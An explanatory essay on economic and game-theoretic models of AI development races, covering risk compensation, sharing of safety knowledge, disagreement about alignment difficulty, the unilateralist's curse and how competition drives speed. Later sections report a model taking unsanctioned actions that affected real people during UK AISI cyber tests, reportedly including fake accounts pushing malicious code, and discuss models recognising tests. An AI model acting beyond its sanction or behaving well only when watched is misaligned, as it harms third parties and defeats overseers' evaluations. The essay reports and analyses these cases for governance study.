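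Higher enmity never makes the safest equilibrium safer, but it does make safety research on the strongest version a more reliable way to reduce risk. Bitter enemies deploy that version even when it is quite dangerous, so they would not change their behavior if it became safer. States with little enmity are more restrained, and safety research can weaken that restraint by making the strongest version more tempting to deploy.

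How the gap between rivals affects safety depends on how desperate the laggard is. Suppose a laggard is otherwise certain to lose, and deploying now would give it a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of changing nothing. Let e be its enmity towards the leader, so that it values winning at 1, losing at 1 − e and a catastrophe at 0. Compared with losing, the gamble is worth 0.3e − 0.2(1 − e), or 0.5e − 0.2, so the laggard should take it if e is above 0.4. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally strong version at a much lower risk. At high enmity, a close race can therefore be safer than one with a capable laggard that expects to lose. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a catastrophe.

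At moderate enmity, or if the laggard's technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. This partly reverses the 2013 model's result that close races between developers with public capabilities are always the dangerous kind. The results differ because knowledge in the newer model makes a state safer as well as stronger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders facing a frustrated laggard might help it catch up or help the leader pull away, though they think reducing enmity may be more effective than either.

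### Risk compensation

People often respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. Drivers with seatbelts, for example, may drive faster. This can happen even when a developer has no rival. Suppose that an AI of capability c is worth c to its developer if it is safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. It is safe with probability 1 − c/S, where S is the level of safety knowledge. The developer's best choice is c = S/2, so more safety knowledge leads to a more capable AI but leaves the risk of catastrophe at 50%.

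Suppose we change this example so that c cannot exceed 10 for technical reasons. Raising S from 10 to 20 still leaves the risk at 50%, but raising it from 20 to 40 halves the risk to 25%, because the developer has no further capability to gain. Suppose instead that c has no limit, but life without AI is worth 10 more than a catastrophe. Better safety tools then increase the risk, because they lead a sensible developer to take a gamble it would otherwise have refused. At S = 10 the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. At S = 20 it builds an AI with a 25% risk, and at S = 40 it builds one with a 37.5% risk.

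Competition strengthens the effect by adding another reward for capability. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous robotic weapons, which major powers had held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety could persuade those powers that the weapons were safe enough even though substantial risks remained.

Their model probably exaggerates how suddenly this happens. A state in the model can only wait or deploy one of at most two versions, so a small change in risk can move it from complete restraint to full deployment. A developer that can adjust its performance gradually, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, will usually give up only part of a safety gain.

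### When sharing safety knowledge helps

A laboratory that discovers a better alignment technique seems to have a strong reason to share it with its rivals, since a catastrophe would harm everybody, but the rivals may use it to compete harder. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore what happens after a breakthrough reaches every developer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which the breakthrough makes every existing design safer, but competing companies then move to riskier designs and lose the whole benefit.

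Easier alignment still improves safety if developers are already close to the highest performance they can achieve at a reasonable cost. This means a small safety breakthrough helps most when companies are reckless, because they have no caution left to give up. Fairly careful companies may respond by taking more risks, so only a large breakthrough is sure to help. Even when companies are reckless, a small breakthrough may not help if the new knowledge also makes it easier to build stronger systems.

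According to Modeling Cooperation, a shared breakthrough can raise total risk in this model only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. This finding is more reassuring than that of Stafford and colleagues, but both groups question whether small improvements increase safety. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing their results until they can reduce the risk substantially.

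They also suggest making a weaker version safer, so that states will choose it over a stronger one. In their example, the strongest version has a 19% risk. If research cuts the risk of the weaker version from 5% to 2%, the lowest equilibrium risk falls from about 10% to 3%. About two thirds of the improvement comes directly from the weaker version's lower risk, because the leader was already deploying it. The rest comes from a change in behaviour, since states that draw level can now settle on the weaker version too.

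Sharing knowledge can also encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The bargain is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Paying the laggard instead may not work, because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that gets all the money at the start can take it and resume the race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

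If both the final prize and the smaller advances along the way are valuable, this bargain requires a moderate gap between leader and laggard, because a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and a laggard that is almost level has too much to give up. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. They don't model spending on safety, but they expect that a laggard's withdrawal would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

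A laboratory can also share safety warnings only with defenders, so that rivals don't treat them as news of progress. In a numerical example by Ding, the chance that a public warning provokes a rival falls from 61% to 8% with a confidential channel, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as it does without one.

### What the newest models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies risk compensation when developers choose how fast to go. Three laboratories each decide what share of their compute to spend on capability research, while safety knowledge accumulates month by month. In the baseline, they spend 50% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research were 25% more productive and they kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise their capability share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. If safety research is twice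 as productive, the risk is 44%, compared with 32% at an unchanged pace. Across the improvements in the paper, the faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk that would occur at an unchanged pace.

Harder alignment speeds up this race too. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the laboratories raise their research share to 95%, the highest the model allows, and the risk reaches 89%. A month of delay is valuable only if it produces useful safety knowledge and much of the danger still remains to be removed. The laboratories therefore gain less from waiting when safety research is unproductive, because they learn too little, and also when it is very productive, because they have less danger left to avoid. A shared belief that alignment is harder than expected could make developers hurry, even though they all fear a catastrophe.

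The laboratories in that model cannot choose how much compute to devote to safety. If a rule raised each laboratory's share from 5% to 25%, they would again race faster, and the risk would fall to 54%. A joint limit on research speed, with the same share for safety, would lower the risk to 4%. Tan sketches a version of his own model in which safety spending raises the rate of safety learning, with diminishing returns, but leaves the full analysis to later work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so all such figures are illustrations.

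In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models developers who choose their own safety spending and finds that competition makes them spend more. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, which use it to serve customers. The firms pay for accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and both they and the provider can collect data to make accidents rarer. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that five firms selling moderately similar products would aim for about 53% more of it than would maximise the industry's profits.

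Easier alignment also produces more safety in this market. If the firms' data becomes half as expensive, they aim for about 41% more safety. This doesn't overturn the race models, since Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. In Tsoy's market, each firm pays for its own accidents, and safety makes it more competitive. In a race that risks a shared catastrophe, much of the benefit of one developer's care goes to its rivals, and taking care may lose it the lead.

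Free safety work can fail to help even in Tsoy's market, for a different reason. If the provider makes its model safer, the firms cut their own safety spending until their products are only as safe as before. Total safety rises only if the provider does more than the firms would have done alone. The provider may not do that much, because it has to bargain over its fees and cannot collect the full value of its work.

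Legal minimum standards could fill the gap, though newer models give different results for weak ones. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, which choose their safety spending in turn. In this model, a weak standard can lower their total spending. Tsoy finds no such effect with several competing firms and a different cost of safety. Very strict standards raise safety in Tsoy's model as long as everyone stays in the market, but they may lead firms to give up the AI or the provider to leave.

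## What changes when developers disagree about how hard alignment is?

One optimistic developer can be enough to start a race. In the two-player example with a shared risk and an enmity of 0.5, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe below 25% races whatever its rival does. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 10%, the other puts it at 40%, and each knows the other's estimate. The optimist races. The pessimist would have held back if its rival had, but since the optimist is racing, the pessimist does better by racing too. It would still race if it became convinced that the risk was even higher.

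If each racer adds its own risk, the pessimist drops out at 40%. That leaves one racer instead of two, but it is the developer less worried about the technology.

### The agreement theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and haven't shared it.

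To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that one developer puts the chance that alignment is hard at two thirds and the other puts it at one third. Let C be the set of situations consistent with everything that is common knowledge between them. The more worried developer's estimate is two thirds whatever it has seen within C, so its average estimate over C is also two thirds. That average equals the prior probability that alignment is hard, given C. The same reasoning for the other developer gives one third. But their common prior gives only one probability that alignment is hard, given C, so the two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

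In a paper that Econlib (2015) quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain the result by saying that a person's opinion summarises everything that person knows. In the earlier example with private tests, a developer that announces an estimate of two thirds reveals that it got a warning.

This only works if people believe the announcement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the theorem requires common knowledge of each person's rationality as well as of their conclusions. AI companies are far from meeting that condition. A company might exaggerate the danger to slow its rivals down, or play it down to avoid regulation. OpenAI's chief executive treated Anthropic's warning about Mythos as marketing.

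Reaching agreement can also take many messages. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites Scott Aaronson's result that two people with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, however complicated the question is. To get within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they would need on the order of 1,000 messages. Without a common prior, the number of messages in Nayebi's own procedure also grows with the number of possible states of the world, and a question like alignment would involve an enormous number of states.

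### Should models assume a common prior?

Most of game theory assumes a common prior. The main argument for this is that if two people had exactly the same information and reasoned correctly, it's hard to see why one should be more worried than the other. A second argument is that without the assumption, modellers could explain any behaviour by giving each player a convenient belief. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the second argument and sets out to show that models without a common prior still rule out some behaviour.

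Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let preferences but not probabilities differ between people, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. The agreement theorem gives another reason to doubt the common prior assumption, because people who seem rational disagree in public all the time, which would be very strange if they all had the same prior.

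The case against assuming a common prior seems stronger for alignment than for most subjects, because developers have so little shared experience to bring their different starting points together. Suppose one developer starts with a 50% probability that alignment is hard and another starts with 5%. They then see three public incidents, each of which they agree was twice as likely if alignment is hard. The first developer should move to 89% and the second to 30%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are further apart than before. It would take ten such incidents, with whatever harm they caused, to bring both above 98%.

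In finance, people who disagree can bet against each other, and those who are usually wrong lose money. Such bets are a weak check on AI developers' beliefs about alignment, because a developer that bet on catastrophe could hardly expect to collect its winnings if one occurred.

If well-informed developers keep disagreeing, at least one condition of the theorem must fail. Their priors may differ, or they may not know what the others really think. A developer may also not be reasoning as Bayes' rule requires, perhaps because believing that alignment is easy is worth a great deal of money to them. The developers' statements won't settle which explanation is right, because Lipman proved that no finite series of questions can rule out a common prior. The explanation matters because sharing evidence helps most when the developers have different evidence.

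### The same prior, different evidence

Suppose five developers all begin with even odds that alignment is hard. Each runs an independent test that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether alignment is easy or hard, and deploys if the test indicates that alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the chance that all five tests are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one developer thinks alignment is easy and deploys. If one such deployment is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is also 41%, compared with 10% if there were only one developer.

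When any one person can go ahead with a project alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If N people each have an independent probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A harmful project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish or biased and the average opinion is excellent. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

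Austin should have treated the other developers' restraint as evidence that alignment is hard. In the example with five developers, one favourable test raises a developer's confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the developer then learns that the other four are holding back because their tests were unfavourable, each of those tests divides the odds by 9. The odds fall to 1 to 729, so its confidence should be about 0.1%.

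A developer can make much of this correction before it sees what the others do. Its decision to deploy matters only if nobody else deploys, so it should ask how likely alignment is to be easy given that nobody else does. Auction bidders use the same reasoning to avoid overpaying, since the winner is usually the bidder with the most inflated estimate.

But the correction should be only partial. If every developer always ignored a favourable test, they would learn nothing from each other's restraint, and nobody would ever deploy a safe AI. Suppose the five developers want the same outcome, and deploying a safe AI gains as much as a catastrophe loses. If they can't communicate, each should act on a favourable test about half the time.

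| How the five developers decide | Someone deploys if alignment is hard | Someone deploys if alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Each acts on a favourable test half the time | 23% | 95% |
| They deploy only if most tests are favourable | 1% | 99% |

If a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as a safe deployment is good, a single favourable test never justifies deployment, even for a developer with no rivals.

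Bostrom and colleagues find the same pattern when people estimate a project's value on a continuous scale. In their example, the true value and each person's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people can each go ahead without the other's agreement, the cutoff rises to 0.54, and with four people it rises to 1. Majority voting does better than these cutoffs. Letting the tallest person decide does nearly as well as the cutoffs, because the decision no longer automatically falls to the most optimistic person.

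The curse also applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If a pause works only when all five developers join, the most optimistic one can block it, just as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. In 1974, by contrast, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following year.

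One objection to deferring to peers is that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that those affected by a decision could also have a vote. For AI, the objection is weaker where a mistake would be irreversible.

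### Why a race hides the evidence

The correction assumes that a developer's opinion can be inferred from its restraint. Bostrom and colleagues can assume this because everyone in their model cares only about the common good, so anyone who thinks a project is harmful leaves it alone. In a race, a developer whose test result is unfavourable may go ahead anyway because it expects its rivals to.

Suppose each developer always races after a favourable test, and races 90% of the time after an unfavourable one. A rival then races 99% of the time if alignment is easy and 91% of the time if it is hard, so seeing it race is almost no evidence either way. Seeing it hold back would still divide the odds that alignment is easy by 9, as before, but a rival now holds back only 9% of the time even if alignment is hard. An outsider who saw all five developers racing might conclude that they all thought alignment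 was easy, when most of them had seen an unfavourable result.

Holding back is also hard to recognise, because a rival that hasn't deployed an AI may have doubts or may have nothing to deploy. If there is an even chance that each of the four rivals has nothing to deploy, their inactivity reduces a developer's confidence from 90% to 50%, rather than to the 0.1% that would follow if all four were known to be holding back. The problem is worst for a developer with a long lead, because it has to decide before it can learn anything from its rivals' behaviour.

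Even a clear warning from four rivals may be weaker evidence than it seems. If all four relied on the same flawed test, their results count as one, and the developer's confidence should fall only to 50%. Companies that use the same benchmarks and read the same research probably share many of their mistakes, so a developer could learn more from one rival that used a different method than from several that used the same one.

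Sharing test results directly would avoid most of these problems. But the results, like the safety warnings in Ding's model, may also reveal how advanced a developer is, and a rival that wants to race has a reason to doubt them.

### When each developer trusts itself more

Developers can also disagree about whose AI is safer. The size of a shared disaster normally cancels out in Tan's model, but this disagreement makes it matter again and speeds up the race.

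Suppose the winner takes everything. A developer thinks its own AI would be aligned with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. As before, an aligned AI is worth V, deployment costs I and a misaligned AI costs everyone D. If the developer deploys first, it expects

π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I.

If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects −(1 − π_rival)D. Subtracting this from the payoff for deploying first gives

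π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium, the value of the disaster that the developer thinks it prevents by getting there before its rival. Deploying is better when V exceeds

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

If I = 10, π_self = 0.8 and D = 50, a developer that thinks its rival is equally safe has a threshold of 10/0.8 = 12.5. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being aligned, the premium is 50 × 0.1 = 5 and the threshold falls to (10 − 5)/0.8 = 6.25. A developer that fears disaster more is then in a greater hurry to deploy. At D = 100, the premium is 10 and the threshold is 0, so the developer would deploy even an AI with no commercial value.

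Both developers may reason this way, but they can't both be right. If each AI actually has a 70% chance of being aligned and V = 6.25, a developer gets about −20.6 on average by deploying and −15 by letting its rival deploy. Each developer therefore rushes to deploy even though doing so leaves it worse off by its own standards.

Tan says that the saviour premium formalises the unilateralist's curse, but the premium depends on who carries out a project, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that the project is equally good or bad whoever does it. A developer under the curse should take its rivals' restraint as a warning, but a would-be saviour expects its rivals to press ahead and so gets no such warning.

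Still, the two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose five developers are equally safe, but each misjudges its advantage over the others by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the most self-confident of the five thinks it is about 12 points safer than the rest. At D = 50, that error alone creates a premium of about 6. This developer is also the most likely to deploy first.

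### When could such a belief be justified?

A developer can have good reason to think it is safer than its rival, even when the two share a prior. Suppose each developer's chance of building an aligned AI is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and each knows only its own. A developer at 80% should expect its rival to be at 70% on average, which is the belief in Tan's formula, so it should deploy above 6.25. A developer at 60% should also expect 70% from its rival, so its premium is negative and its threshold rises from 16.7 to 25. Honest self-assessment would therefore lead more careful developers to deploy sooner and less careful ones to deploy later.

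If developers judged themselves honestly from a common prior, about half of them in this example would say that a rival was probably safer. In Tan's reading, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have each publicly claimed that their own company is the safer one. These three claims are weak evidence, because leaders who doubted their own companies might have dropped out or kept quiet. Still, it would be more reassuring if someone at a frontier company occasionally said that a rival was safer.

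Even a justified belief supports deploying first only if the rival would otherwise deploy. Any doubt about this raises the threshold, as it does without a premium. In the example, a one in three chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 6.25 back to 12.5, which cancels the saviour premium.

The developer must also remain safer than its rival after hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment grows with years of research. At a learning rate of 0.2, it is 70% after six years and 80% after eight. If the developer's only advantage is two extra years of research, it loses that advantage by deploying two years early to beat its rival.

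Amodei makes a somewhat different argument for staying at the frontier, which is that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October reply to a critic in which he calls this a "race to the top". In Tan's terms, the benefit comes from raising π_rival. But if that succeeds, the saviour premium shrinks, which weakens the reason to deploy first. The critic had also listed an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

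### How far do developers and evaluators agree?

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company hadn't noticed. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed.

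Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

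So Anthropic and METR roughly agreed about the present danger while disagreeing about how much is known about alignment. That disagreement can matter a great deal as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two observers both put the risk from current models at 1%. One thinks there is a 2% chance that the models are capable of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance that they would do so if they could. The other reverses the two numbers. Once models are certainly capable enough, the first observer will put the risk at 50% and the second at 2%, a difference that a survey of today's risk alone would miss.

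The two organisations have also differed over AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion on this subject. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time drawing on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. However, it still differed from Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

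Another dispute began with tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the models might have known they were being tested.

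Developers who disagree about how hard alignment is wouldn't settle the question by running more tests that a model can recognise as tests. If a well-trained model and a model that recognises tests would both behave well, good behaviour is equally likely from either, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change either side's view. Only evidence from situations that a model can't tell apart from real use would reduce the disagreement.

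Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the whole field has this problem. It has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether good benchmark scores only show that models were trained to do well on the benchmarks. She observes that some researchers and industry leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to slow development soon. But if they reached that view through private judgement, others can't easily check it or learn from it. Individual forecasts don't help much either. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10% is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its current models pose low risk, because the two cover different periods and different systems.

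Some developers have begun to pool evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might operate outside their control. An evaluator that sees evidence from several rivals can notice when all of them have had the same warning, and could in time test a company's claim to be safer than the others. But the pilot covered agents the companies were already using, and developers can agree about those while disagreeing about how hard it will be to align their successors.

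## How much does competition add to speed and risk, and does the number of developers matter?

Developers who pooled their evidence and agreed about the danger would still compete with each other. Two economic models from 2026 address how much of the remaining speed and risk comes from that competition. In both, every developer has the same correct beliefs about the danger, so none races out of optimism. More developers usually mean more risk in both models, but for different reasons.

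### A fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. A small example, with illustrative formulas and numbers chosen for simplicity, shows how their main results can arise.

Suppose n identical firms split a fixed pool of resources equally, and each puts a fraction z of its resources into speed. AGI would take one year on average if the whole pool went into speed, and two years if half of it did. A firm's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability z. The first firm to build a safe AGI gets 1 and the others get 0, while every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

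Now let one firm add a little speed. An AGI built by this firm is worth (1 − z) − z = 1 − 2z to it on average. The extra speed also takes resources away from safety, which makes all of the firm's work riskier and costs it another 2z. And if the firm succeeds, the race is over, so it gives up U, the payoff it expected from letting the race go on. It therefore adds speed until

1 − 4z = U.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation, which means dividing the same total resources among more firms, raises both total speed and conditional risk (the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds AGI). Each firm wins less often but suffers just as much from a catastrophe, so U falls. A firm with poorer prospects gives up less by hurrying, so z rises.

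| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the risk) | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI to each firm | Risk if all firms had twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.71 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.9% | 3.6 years | −0.16 | 28.5% |

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, three firms in this example. Each firm expects to gain when somebody reaches AGI if there are fewer firms than that, but if there are more, each expects to lose and they race anyway.

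Firms stay in the race despite a negative expected payoff because leaving doesn't protect them. With six firms, each expects a payoff of about −0.12. A firm that dropped out would expect about −0.20, since the other five would carry on and could still cause a catastrophe. In an interview about the paper, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

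Developers also race at a loss in Tan's suicide region, but there a larger disaster widens the range in which this happens. Here, adding rivals is enough to make them race at a loss. All six firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, so all six might support a ban while continuing to race. Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that AI companies that ask for regulation may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, as well as out of public spirit.

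The last column of the table shows why extra resources can help or harm. U depends on what AGI is worth to a firm and on how soon it arrives. Richer firms reach AGI sooner, which moves U further from zero. If AGI has a positive value, U rises, and firms take more care because hurrying gains them little when AGI is coming soon anyway. If its value is negative, U falls, and holding back becomes less worthwhile because it delays a bad outcome only briefly, rather than for a long time.

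Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the effect of extra resources on risk reverses at their critical market size, although extra resources bring AGI closer whether the market is above or below that size. A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry with very few firms more dangerous. In the example, this effect is substantial only for a single firm, so its direction deserves more attention than its size.

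### Mergers, commitments and a public project

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and capability. In the example, merging six firms into two lowers the risk from 27.9% to 22.1%, and doubling their resources then lowers it to 21.4%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the merger. The example leaves out what customers would lose from having only two suppliers, and Dziuda concludes only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

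A firm may also gain by committing itself to caution. Suppose one of two firms binds itself to spending 20% on speed instead of 22.1%. The race becomes safer, which raises the rival's U, so the rival slows down too, to 21.6%. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.116 to 0.119, while its rival's rises more, to 0.134. If the first firm went as far as 10%, its payoff would fall to 0.085. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do better to speed up again.

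Another policy in the paper is a cautious public project, which UChicago Harris reports could provide a safer route to AGI while encouraging private firms to take more care. In the example, the first effect is more dependable. Suppose the government starts a perfectly safe project that would take five years on its own, and its success is worth nothing to the private firms. The overall risk falls from 22% to 13% with two private firms and from 28% to 15% with six, mainly because the public project often wins. The six firms become slightly more careful, but the two firms become less careful because the newcomer threatens the profit they expected from the race. The two firms would become more careful only if a public success also benefited them.

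Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also delay entry to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms enter. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, a developer gains nothing by waiting and risks losing the race.

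### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models the three laboratories that sped up when safety research improved. Gan also asks how much longer AI development would take if one rule set the speed of every laboratory. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers.

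Two kinds of hazard arise during takeoff. Using a capable model creates risk that builds up every month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with every step in capability. Safety knowledge grows over time and reduces both hazards. A laboratory that goes more slowly therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

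Gan calls the net effect the value of a month. It measures how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the speed of the baseline race, the value of a month is 8.3%, so one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083.

If a common rule delays all laboratories by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes, and each loses only 0.25% to discounting. To maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, the rule should slow them down until another month removes only 0.25% of hazard.

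A laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard. It also pays more, because on top of the 0.25% it loses 2.5% through worse odds of winning the commercial prize. It stops slowing down when a third of the value of a month equals 2.75%, or in other words when a month is worth about 8.3%. For N laboratories, the general condition is

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%.

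Racing laboratories devote 50% of their compute to capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Laboratories under the common rule devote 0.06%, take 69 months and run a risk of 5.8%, or 4.1% if they must also devote a quarter of their compute to safety.

A research share of 0.06% is almost a pause. It can still produce results within six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so they end up with about 2,900 times as much as they started with. A milder rule would also reduce the risk a lot. If it could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would be 47%. Both rules are designed to maximize the laboratories' joint payoff rather than society's, so they leave out the benefits to customers and any losses from a catastrophe beyond the laboratories' own.

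### The prize and the shared hazard

Unlike laboratories under the common rule, racing laboratories compete for the prize and ignore the losses that their speed may inflict on their rivals. Gan calls this second difference the hazard externality. The table shows the model's results with one or both differences removed.

| Version of the model | Value of a month at which laboratories stop slowing down | Research share | Risk |
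|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Arrival dates don't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the harm from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

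The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm gives every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to the harm. Making laboratories answer for their rivals' losses would by itself remove 61% of the difference between racing and the common rule, so it would be misleading to attribute nine tenths of the danger to the prize.

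### Where the numbers come from

Gan presents the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk as a scenario, not as estimates. They come from a worked example in a blog post by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the post in most of a week and described it as less polished than its earlier plan. In the same example, government caps on risk would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses the 40% figure to set how productive safety research is, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk by the same amount.

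There is even less evidence for the value of κ, the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then chooses the κ that makes 50% an equilibrium. With that κ, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. That figure may be realistic, but the method attributes to the prize all the speed that discounting and the externality can't explain. If real laboratories race partly because their leaders don't believe the risk is 75%, the method will wrongly attribute that speed to the prize as well.

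Lowering the assumed risk changes the answer considerably. With a 25% risk at full speed and κ fitted again, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, averaging 44%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the externality alone would push the laboratories past a 50% research share.

Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. But in this model, developers who shared the same estimates for a full-speed takeoff would race even without a prize for being first.

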